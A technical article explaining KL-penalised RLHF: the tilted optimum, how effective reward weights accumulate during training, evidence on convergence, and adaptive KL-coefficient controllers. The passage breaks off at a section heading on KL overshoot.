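# Adaptive KL coefficients and changing reward weights in RLHF training

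## Reward weights, the KL penalty and the tilted optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model that can already write fluent text so that people prefer its answers. Developers sample responses to a set of prompts, score them, and change the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x. A second model, usually a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, is the reference model, and the training objective penalizes the policy for moving away from it. How much each score affects the finished model depends as much on the size of that penalty as on the scores themselves.

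The scores come from either a reward model or a program. A reward model is a network that outputs a single number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which people compare pairs of responses and developers fit the reward model to their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two rewards determines the chance that a labeller prefers the response with the higher reward. That chance is 50% for a gap of 0 and 73% for a gap of 1. A reward from a program is called a verifiable reward; for example, the program might check a mathematical answer and return 1 or 0. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective is the same for both sources. Many training runs add several rewards together, for example one each for correctness, format and length.

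Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the reference gives each of two responses half the time and the policy always gives the same one of them, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

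Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give two further reasons for the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and in their experiments on writing style the labellers judged style alone, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

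Ziegler and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a batch of responses, and each one receives the reward model's score minus β times its log ratio to the reference model, where β is the KL coefficient. A separate network, the value function, predicts the reward. The advantage is how much better the response did than that prediction, and the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens with negative ones. PPO makes several updates from one batch, so it clips them. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. This limit is measured from the policy that wrote the batch, not the reference model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that clipping never takes effect when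 the steps are small enough.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy samples a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four responses earn the same reward, all four advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped update, usually with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

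### The objective and its maximiser

Both algorithms take many small steps towards the solution of a problem that has an exact answer on paper. With reward terms r_i and a multiplier w_i in front of each, the objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[Σ w_i r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the expectation runs over responses that the policy writes. A weighted sum is the common way to combine rewards, though *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) stresses that it is one option among several.

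To find the maximiser, fix a prompt and write R(y) for the weighted sum Σ w_i r_i(y). The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a candidate distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling so that the total is 1:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that in place of R(y) in the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

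J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt, the tilted optimum, is the unique maximiser. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in this form. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the result back through control theory, where Todorov and Kappen had versions of it in the mid-2000s.

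*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint. This derivation shows that, at the optimum, reward minus β times the log ratio is the same for every response, so moving a little probability from one response to another would not increase the objective.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0, and β = 0.25. The tilt multiplies the better response's weight by exp(1/0.25) = e^4, about 54.6, and the worse one's by 1. The odds are therefore 54.6 to 1, which gives the better response a probability of 98.2%. The KL is 0.603 nats, and the objective is 0.982 − 0.25 × 0.603, or 0.831. A policy that always gave the better response would have a reward of 1 but an objective of only 0.827 after the penalty, so the optimal policy still gives the worse one 1.8% of the time.

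A small β magnifies small differences in reward. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^10, about 22,000, so a response 22,000 times less likely than another under the reference becomes equally likely at the optimum. The same gap gives a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, and 28 at the 0.03 they used for Reddit posts. On an unrescaled Bradley–Terry reward model, a gap of 0.1 means that labellers would choose the better response 52.5% of the time, but the optimum at β = 0.01 favours it by 22,000 to 1 if the reference gives both responses equal probability. An error of 0.1 in the reward model is magnified by the same factor. As β goes to 0, the distribution concentrates entirely on the highest-reward responses among those the reference can produce (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

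### One factor for each reward

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the reward terms separate:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · Π exp(w_i r_i(y)/β) / Z

Each reward term multiplies the reference probability by its own factor. The log ratio of the policy to the reference is Σ (w_i/β) r_i(y) − log Z.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, trained one policy for each reward, all from the same reference, and mixed the policies' next-token predictions in chosen proportions at generation time. If each policy were at its own tilted optimum, the weighted product of their probabilities over complete responses would equal the optimum for the weighted reward, with no further training. On a Reddit summarisation task with policies trained by PPO, the mixtures generally did better than models retrained on each weighted sum. On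 a dialogue task, they did worse than retrained models when the two rewards were harmlessness and humour. These results give the formula some support but test it only loosely, because the mixing happened token by token and the formula applies to complete responses. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, construct a two-token example in which token-level mixing gives one branch a probability of 5/8, while the product over whole responses gives 1/2.

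### Three meanings of "weight"

When someone says that a reward has a weight of 0.2, they normally mean the nominal weight, w_i, which is the multiplier in the configuration file. What acts on the optimal policy is the effective weight, λ_i = w_i/β. The relative weight is the ratio between the effective weights of two terms, and β cancels out of it. Suppose a designer gives correctness a nominal weight of 1 and brevity 0.2, with both rewards running from 0 to 1:

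| | Nominal weight | Effective weight at β = 0.25 | Effective weight at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Correctness relative to brevity | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Cutting β to a fifth, with the reward weights unchanged, gives brevity as much influence on the optimum as correctness had before. Correctness still counts five times as much as brevity. If a correct, long-winded answer and a wrong, brief one are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimum favours the correct one by e^3.2 (about 25 to 1) at the higher β and by e^16 (about 9 million to 1) at the lower.

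A nominal weight therefore means little without β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) observes that multiplying every reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt also has no effect, because the constant cancels against Z. Only reward gaps between responses to the same prompt matter. Because λ_i applies per point of reward, a term scored from 0 to 10 can have ten times the influence of one scored from 0 to 1 with the same effective weight.

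### Equal weights and unequal changes

Even on matched scales, two reward terms with the same effective weight can change behaviour by very different amounts. Dymetman notes that a term's average under the tilted optimum is the derivative of log Z with respect to its effective weight. The second derivative is the term's variance under the same distribution, so this variance is the rate at which the average rises with the weight. Extra weight therefore raises a term's average only as long as the policy's responses still differ on that term.

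Suppose a correctness reward is 1 or 0, and the reference answers a prompt correctly half the time. An effective weight of 1 raises accuracy to 73%, a weight of 2 to 88%, and a weight of 4 to 98.2%. Doubling the weight to 8 adds less than two percentage points, because almost no wrong answers remain. Suppose there is also a style score, independent of correctness and normally distributed under the reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average under the tilted optimum equals its effective weight, so doubling the weight from 4 to 8 also doubles the average from 4 to 8. When both terms have an effective weight of 4, correctness has risen by just under one of its own standard deviations (it cannot rise by more than one) and style by four. Real style scores also have a ceiling, but the policy may be writing very odd text before it reaches that ceiling.

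Accuracy at the optimum also depends on the reference's accuracy. With the same effective weight of 4, accuracy rises from 0.1% to only 5.2% on one prompt, and from 99% to 99.98% on another.

### When the formula describes a trained model

The derivation is exact, but it concerns a fixed problem and a policy free to take any shape. For the tilted optimum to describe the model at the end of a training run, five premises have to hold:

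1. The KL coefficient β keeps one value throughout.
2. The nominal weights stay fixed, and so do the rewards they multiply.
3. The reference model stays the same. If developers replace it with the current policy and optimise fully again, the exponential factors accumulate: after k such rounds the result is the optimum for β/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows.
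4. The update follows the correct gradient of the KL penalty, which depends on how the code estimates the penalty and where it enters.
5. Training runs long enough to arrive, and terms with different effective weights need not approach their final size at the same pace.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a fixed reward model and a fixed reference a strong assumption, and early RLHF practice supports this. Ziegler and colleagues continually adjusted β to reach a chosen KL in some runs, and retrained the reward model 19 times during training in others. Korbak and colleagues note that the tilted optimum may lie outside the set of distributions that a given network can represent. In that case, training can at best approximate it, whatever the schedule.

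Ziegler and colleagues also compared PPO directly with the tilted optimum, using a small model of 124 million parameters and a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier. They estimated the optimum's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training episodes, the length of their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimal reward at the same KL. Much longer training closed most of the gap. So on this one simple task, the formula predicted the reward that PPO approached with long training, but overestimated what it reached in a run of normal length.

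The comparison works only near the reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats tilting as an idealised form of KL-penalised training and applies the same reweighting to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The measured KL of a pool that size cannot exceed log 8,192, about 9.0 nats, however sharp the reweighting. This limit is below the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted when they trained on human judgements of sentiment.

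## How effective reward weights build up during training

When training starts, the policy is a copy of the reference model and every effective weight is zero. The tilted optimum gives the value at which each weight would settle, w_i/β, but not how long that takes or what the weights are when a developer stops the run. Answering those questions requires a model of a single update. The simplest one treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for every response to a prompt, and assumes that the developer knows every response's reward exactly.

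### One step of an idealised update

Let L_t(y) be the log ratio log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) at step t, and call R(y) − β L_t(y) the penalised reward of a response. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that this quantity multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient of the KL-penalised objective. The idealised update adds η times the penalised reward to the response's log-probability, where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

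log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η [R(y) − β L_t(y)] + constant

Subtracting log π_ref(y) from both sides gives

L_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) L_t(y) + η Σ w_i r_i(y) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so it has no effect on the odds between two responses. If L_t is a weighted sum of the reward terms, so is L_{t+1}. At the start L_0 is zero everywhere, which is such a sum with all its weights at zero. The log ratio therefore keeps this form at every step, and the effective weights follow a recursion of their own:

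λ_i(t+1) = (1 − ηβ_t) λ_i(t) + η w_i(t)

Here β and w_i have a step index because the derivation allows them to change between steps.

On a table of probabilities this update is the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution instead of how much it changes the parameters. Mirror descent leads to the same place. In that method, each update maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for leaving the current point. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use it for whole conversations. Their update maximises η times the expected value, minus ηβ times the KL to the reference, minus (1 − ηβ) times the KL to the current policy. The exact solution is a product of three factors:

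π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · exp(η Q(y))

where Q(y) is the expected value of giving response y. In a single turn, Q is the reward plus a constant, and taking logarithms returns the recursion above. Lang and colleagues prove that the version of their algorithm with a learned reward model converges to the KL-penalised optimum.

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) studies a closely related method, magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the policy toward a fixed "magnet" policy at every step. With the reference model as the magnet, each step changes the effective weight from λ_i to (λ_i + ηw_i)/(1 + ηβ). The limit is still w_i/β, and for small steps the update is almost the same as the previous rule. With η = 0.05 and β = 0.1, magnetic mirror descent keeps 99.502% of the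 old weight at each step, and the previous rule keeps 99.500%. The paper shows that the difference is equivalent to changing the step size. Under its conditions, the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per step. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence at the same kind of rate for a broader class of penalties.

The product π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(ηR) is, up to a constant factor, the tilted optimum raised to the power ηβ, so the new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the tilted optimum. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) describes the corresponding update for continuous actions in these terms. Each step covers a fraction ηβ of the remaining distance in log-probability, so a single step would reach the tilted optimum if ηβ = 1.

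### Halving β in a short run

With β and the nominal weights constant, the recursion has a closed solution:

λ_i(t) = (w_i/β) · [1 − (1 − ηβ)^t]

At each step, the effective weight loses a fraction ηβ of its accumulated value and gains ηw_i, so a larger β makes earlier contributions fade faster. Early in training, little has accumulated, so the weight grows by about ηw_i per step regardless of β. It levels off at w_i/β, where the loss equals the gain. The weight covers 63% of the distance to that value in about 1/(ηβ) steps and 95% in about three times as many.

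With η = 0.05 and a nominal weight of 1, the effective weight grows as follows:

| Steps | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0 | Increase from halving β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 12% |
| 200 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10 | 24% |
| 500 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 25 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 50 | 85% |
| Limit | 10 | 20 | none | 100% |

At the optimum, halving β doubles the effective weight. After 100 steps, however, halving β has raised the effective weight by only 12%, and even removing the penalty would have raised it by only 27%. A developer who compared the two values of β in 100-step trials could reasonably conclude that the choice hardly matters, and then find a large difference in a run of 1,000 steps. Doubling the nominal weight, however, doubles the effective weight at every step. At β = 0.1, training would have to continue to about step 310 to double the effective weight reached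 at step 100.

The KL follows the same pattern. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference with a standard deviation of 1, the KL at effective weight λ is λ²/2. At step 100, the two penalised runs have KLs of 7.8 and 9.8 nats, while their optima are at 50 and 200 nats.

All the reward terms share one forgetting factor, so terms that enter at the first step with constant nominal weights keep the ratio of those weights throughout training, even if β changes. With the earlier nominal weights of 1 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, the effective weights after 100 steps at β = 0.1 are 3.9 and 0.8. The partly trained policy is the exact tilted optimum for a larger coefficient, β/[1 − (1 − ηβ)^t], which is about 0.25 here. Stopping early therefore produces the same model as training to convergence with a heavier penalty, as long as the idealised update holds and the nominal weights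 stay constant.

### Reward terms that change or disappear

When the nominal weights change during training, the effective weights depend on the order of the changes. The reward applied at step s contributes ηw_i(s) · (1 − ηβ)^(t−1−s) to the effective weight at a later step t, so older contributions decay, and they decay faster when β is larger. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a contribution halves in 138 steps.

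Suppose a designer adds a bonus for a particular answer format during the first 200 steps, until the policy has picked up the format, and then deletes the bonus from the configuration. Its effective weight at that moment is 6.3. After another 200 steps it is still 2.3, which multiplies the odds of a formatted answer against an unformatted one by about 10 compared with the reference model. The effective weight takes about 830 steps after the deletion to drop below 0.1, although the nominal weight in the configuration file is zero throughout that time.

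Without a KL penalty (β = 0), λ_i is η times the sum of all the nominal weights that the term has had, so the bonus never fades. Its effective weight is 10 when the designer deletes it and stays at 10, which corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in the odds. To remove the effect, the designer would have to apply the opposite weight, −1, for 200 steps.

A reward added partway through training has a lower effective weight than one present from the start, even if their nominal weights are equal. Suppose correctness and brevity both have a nominal weight of 1, but brevity is added at step 200. At step 400, their effective weights are 8.7 and 6.3 with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and 20 and 10 without a penalty. The penalty gradually removes this difference, and the effective weights eventually become equal only in a penalised run.

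*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for exact steps, replacing the reference with the current policy at every step leads to the same pure accumulation. The KL penalty then limits the size of each step but does not pull the policy back towards the base model. In practice, these reference resets and planned changes of β behave differently enough to need their own treatment.

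### Where real training departs from the recursion

Developers train language models with ordinary gradients of a network's parameters, rather than natural-gradient updates to a table of scores. Even on a table, the ordinary gradient differs from the natural gradient because it multiplies each response's step by the response's current probability. For example, if three responses have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, the natural gradient improves the odds of the best response against the second-best. The ordinary gradient worsens those odds at first, because the second-best response is three times as common and so its score rises nearly twice as fast.

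Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the probability of that response becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising, and training then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. Their proof uses exact gradients and a tabular policy, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters causes the collapse. A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent it either if the penalty is weak enough to permit a near-optimal reward. This is a worst case, but it shows that training can take extremely long even when the convergence guarantees in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) hold. Those guarantees establish that the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the optimum, but their constants depend on how rare the best response becomes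 during training.

PPO is closer to the idealised update than a single gradient step is. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO with a KL penalty to the previous policy approximates both mirror descent and the natural policy gradient. Some newer algorithms target the update directly, such as a family discussed by Huang and colleagues that fits log policy ratios to rewards with a squared loss and includes the methods behind the Kimi language models. Other implementations depart from the theory for convenience. When Lang and colleagues trained actual language models, they dropped the penalty for departing from the current policy and kept only the one for departing from the reference, reasoning that the reference penalty already provides stability.

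Shared parameters are a larger departure, because an update on one prompt changes the responses to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy that first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. For a prompt outside the training set, the log ratio of a strategy is a weighted sum of its log ratios on the training prompts, where the weights measure how much the prompts' internal features overlap. Suppose a new prompt has an overlap of 0.5 with each of four training prompts, and the policy favours the same strategy on all four with an effective weight of 4. The effective weight on the new prompt is then 8, although no one computed a reward on it. If that strategy does not work there, training has made the model worse at the new task. In their experiments, Qwen and Gemma models trained on identical mathematics problems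 moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Adam, a standard optimiser, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of its typical magnitude, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves the steps almost unchanged. In the recursion, multiplying β and every nominal weight by ten makes the effective weights approach the same limits ten times as fast, but with Adam it makes almost no difference. For the same reason, doubling the only reward in a run without a KL penalty doubles λ in the recursion but has little effect with Adam. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) rescale reward-model scores after the experiments and use this property to argue that the rescaling probably did not matter for their reinforcement-learning runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty.

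PPO's clipping also slows the build-up. Gao and colleagues describe it as an implicit penalty on distance from a recent policy, which makes the KL to the initial policy grow much more slowly. Because that penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, it should affect how fast the policy changes more than where it ends up.

The effective weight of a rare behaviour will not grow at the rate the recursion gives, because a training step can reinforce only behaviours that appear in its batch. If a rewarded behaviour appears once in 10,000 responses, a step with 8,192 responses (the size that Cheng and colleagues use) will often contain no example of it. Sampling noise also adds random error to the log ratio. The penalty multiplies this error, like the rest of the log ratio, by 1 − ηβ at each step. If each step adds an independent error of size σ, the accumulated error settles at about 10σ with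 β = 0.1 and η = 0.05. Without a penalty, it reaches about 32σ after 1,000 steps and keeps growing.

### Evidence on whether runs reach the optimum

In early RLHF runs by Ziegler and colleagues, models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KLs. The tilted optimum for a given reward and β has exactly one KL, so these runs cannot all have reached their optimum unless their reward models also differed. Because the variation made models hard to compare, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a controller that adjusts β.

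The recursion helps interpret the gap that the same team found between PPO and the optimal reward, because they measured it at equal KL. An unfinished run that followed the idealised update would be the exact optimum for a larger β, so it would lie on the optimal curve at a lower KL than intended. Their PPO runs lay below the curve, which means part of the KL must have come from changes that did not raise the reward. A tabular policy with exact updates could not produce this gap. Since the gap mostly closed with longer training, those changes were largely temporary, at least for a small model writing 24-token continuations for a single reward.

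Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, to avoid paying for labels. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised policies against the proxies with PPO. When they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they found that the gold score followed the same curve against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, with or without a penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier on that curve, an effect they compare to early stopping.

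For one reward with a constant weight, the recursion implies that every policy along the way has the form π_ref · exp(λR), and β only determines how large λ is at a given step. A penalised run and an unpenalised run stopped at the same KL would therefore be the same model. But penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs at the same KL, which contradicts this prediction. One possible explanation is that sampling error accumulates and raises KL without raising reward, and that only a penalty removes it. In that case, some of the gain should also appear in the gold score, but the team measured no gain there. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it only weakly supports a general rule that a penalty is no better than stopping early.

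In the same experiments, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty. An effective weight that grows linearly would produce this, since KL is proportional to λ² close to the reference, but so would any other steady movement in one direction. The quadratic growth is evidence against random drift as the main cause, because independent errors would make KL grow linearly with the number of steps.

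Sweeps over the KL coefficient β give less direct evidence. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), plots human ratings against β. Values of 0 and 2 did poorly and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02, even though the updates also included ordinary pretraining text. If the difference between 0 and 0.01 is real, the runs were long enough for even a weak penalty to have an effect. However, at a given step size, a run at β = 2 approaches its optimum 200 times as fast as a run at β = 0.01, so the sweep may be comparing a converged model with one that is far from converged.

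In *SuperHF* (2023), a sweep of the KL coefficient β with all other settings fixed gave a test reward of −2.86 at β = 0, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. At the tilted optimum, however, the average training reward can only fall as β rises, because the effective reward weight falls. The paper attributes the poor results at low β to unstable training, which would mean those runs never came near their optimum. Exploitation of the training reward could also have contributed, since the table reports a test reward. The other hyperparameters came from the best run, which may have put low values of β at a disadvantage.

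The best β also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that performance dropped sharply at small β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and dropped less with a 70-billion-parameter one. Even with a single reward model, the best β depended on the benchmark. The lowest β gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat quality with a GPT-4 judge, but hurt performance on grade-school mathematics. Because of the recursion, the result of a sweep is also specific to the length of its runs. If a developer trains for longer at the β that won a short sweep, the effective reward weights will be higher than they were in the sweep.

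These sweeps and comparisons date from 2019 to 2024, and the models were small or are now old. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent experiment in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Their algorithm fits the value of each next token by least squares, and they prove that its exact steps match those of a modified PPO with two KL penalties, one to the previous policy and one to the reference. On summarisation and dialogue tasks with a 1-billion-parameter model, it optimised the KL-penalised objective about as well as PPO, yet a language model acting as judge consistently preferred its responses. The objective has a unique optimum, so this preference implies that at least one of the algorithms didn't reach it. Policies with similar objective values can still differ considerably, because a policy's shortfall from the maximum is β times its KL to the tilted optimum. At β = 0.05, a shortfall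 of 0.05 corresponds to a KL of 1 nat.

For current runs on reasoning tasks, the number of steps alone is not enough to determine the effective reward weight. Cheng and colleagues trained with GRPO for 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but that rate applies to the network's parameters and cannot be used as η, which applies to log-probabilities. They compared 16 responses per question before and after training. The average number of distinct solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. Training had clearly reweighted the strategies without reducing the model to one per question. This is consistent with either a moderate effective weight or a high weight on a reward that several strategies satisfy equally well.

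### Measuring the effective weights at a checkpoint

A developer can estimate the effective weights from a saved checkpoint without knowing η or the history of the run. The estimate uses the weights' definition, by which the log ratio on any one prompt should equal Σ λ_i r_i plus a constant. Brown and colleagues build their algorithm on the same identity at the optimum, where a token's value is β times its log ratio plus a term that does not depend on the token.

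The measurement is an ordinary linear regression:

1. Collect several responses to each of many prompts.
2. Add up each response's token log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model, and take the difference. This is the log ratio.
3. Compute every raw reward term for every response, before multiplying by the nominal weights.
4. Subtract each prompt's average from its log ratios and from its reward terms, which removes the constant.
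5. Fit the log ratios to the reward terms by least squares. The slopes are the estimates of λ_i.

As a check, take the policy after 100 steps in the earlier example, with weights of 3.9 on correctness and 0.8 on brevity, and four responses that the reference finds equally likely:

| Response | Log ratio |
|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1.0 |
| Correct and long | 0.2 |
| Wrong and brief | −2.9 |
| Wrong and long | −3.7 |

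Changing an answer from wrong to correct raises the log ratio by 3.9 at either length, and changing it from long to brief raises it by 0.8 whether or not it is correct. At β = 0.1 the optimum would have weights of 10 and 2, so the weights are in the intended ratio of about 5 to 1, and the run is 39% of the way to the optimum. Repeating the fit at later checkpoints shows whether the weights are still rising.

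On a real model the points will not lie on a plane, and the share of the variance that the fit explains is as important as the slopes. If the reward terms account for only a small part of the variation in the log ratio, most of what training changed is unrelated to the rewards as measured. An exact tilt gives the same slopes for any set of varied responses, but with an approximate tilt the slopes depend on which responses are used. Responses from the policy reflect its current behaviour but may include too few wrong answers to estimate the weight on correctness. Mixing in responses from the reference model restores the variation.

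A drift of only 0.01 nats per token adds 5 nats over a 500-token response. If the regression leaves out response length, the fit will attribute that drift to whichever reward term varies with length. Including length as an extra term, even when no reward depends on it, separates the drift from the reward's effect.

Correlated reward terms make the individual weights uncertain. If two terms have a correlation of 0.9 within prompts, the standard errors of their slopes are 2.3 times as large as for uncorrelated terms, and at 0.99 they are 7 times as large. When two terms always move together, the data determine only a combination of their weights, and the split between them is arbitrary. The estimates can still predict the policy's behaviour well, because only the combination matters for the responses that occur.

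Omitting one of two correlated terms is worse than including both, because the standard errors don't show the resulting bias. Suppose that helpfulness has a true weight of 4 and a confident tone has 2, with equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5. A regression on helpfulness alone gives it a weight of 5. A format bonus deleted from the configuration file at step 200 causes the same bias if it is also left out of the regression, so every term the run has ever used belongs in the regression. Where two terms are too closely correlated to separate, the developer can write pairs of responses that differ in only one of them, such as a short and a long version of the same correct solution. Dividing the difference in log ratio by the difference in that term estimates its weight directly.

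## Controllers that adjust the KL coefficient to reach a target

A developer who fixes β does not know in advance what KL the run will end at, because that also depends on the reward, the length of the run and, as the early RLHF experiments showed, the random seed. With a target-KL controller, the developer chooses the KL instead, and a rule adjusts β during training to bring the measured KL to that value. The values of β then depend on the run, and the effective weights change with β.

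### PPO's original penalty

The first rule of this kind for PPO limited a different distance. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed two ways to keep each update small. One is the clipping described earlier. The other subtracts β times the KL between the policy that wrote the batch and the policy after the update, and then adjusts β for the next batch:

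- If the KL was below the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If the KL was above 1.5 times the target, double β.
- Otherwise, leave β alone.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (Schulman et al., 2017) describes a rule that adjusts the KL coefficient β after each policy update. The rule halves β if the measured KL divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is above the target times 1.5. The paper gives the reason for adjusting β during training: it is hard to choose a single value that works well across different problems, or even within one problem, because the problem changes as the policy learns. The rule is coarse, but the paper reports that it is not very sensitive to the values 1.5 and 2, and that the starting β hardly matters because the rule quickly corrects it.

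On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the adaptive penalty averaged 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 for KL targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The best fixed β scored 0.72 and the best clipping setting 0.82. Adapting β therefore improved little on a well-chosen constant, and clipping, which outperformed both, became the standard form of PPO.

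This penalty limits how far the policy moves in one update, but not how far it moves in total. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, n updates of 0.01 nats each in the same direction leave the policy 0.01 × n² nats from its starting point. That is 1 nat after 10 updates, 9 after 30 and 100 after 100. Nothing in the rule pulls the policy back to its starting point, and the rule's β is not the β of the tilted optimum.

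Many PPO implementations also have a separate setting called "target KL", which stops the program from reusing a batch once the policy has moved too far from the policy that generated it. This setting doesn't change any coefficient or use the reference model, so a value of 0.01 doesn't indicate how far the finished model will be from the reference.

### A target for the distance from the reference

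Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the KL from the reference model. After each batch, their controller computes a relative error and multiplies β by a factor close to 1:

e_t = clip(KL_t / KL_target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The multiplier 0.1 is called the gain. If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, the error is 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At a KL of 15, the unclipped error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%.

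They wanted to make runs with different seeds comparable. A model that has moved further from the reference usually has a higher reward, so at equal β a method can look better only because its model moved further. They set a target of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment, both on continuations of 24 tokens. In tests with a known reward and a small model, the target was 8 nats. For summarisation, they kept β constant.

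The clip limits the change in β to at most 2% per batch. At that rate, β takes about 35 batches to double or halve, and about 115 to change by a factor of ten. The team used 1,024 responses per batch for its style tasks, so 35 batches are about 36,000 responses. Its runs of 2 million responses had about 1,950 batches, enough for β to double many times.

Code libraries usually write the same rule with a "horizon" instead of a gain:

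β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + e_t · n / horizon)

Here n is the number of responses in the batch, and the usual default horizon is 10,000. With 1,024 responses, the gain is 0.102, which matches the published 0.1. A developer who keeps the default horizon but uses 64 responses per batch gets a gain of 0.0064, so β takes about 540 batches to double. Doubling β takes about 35,000 responses, roughly regardless of batch size, but this approximation fails for very large batches. At 50,000 responses per batch, the largest downward step would multiply β by zero, and later multiplications could not restore it.

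### Why the KL overshoots

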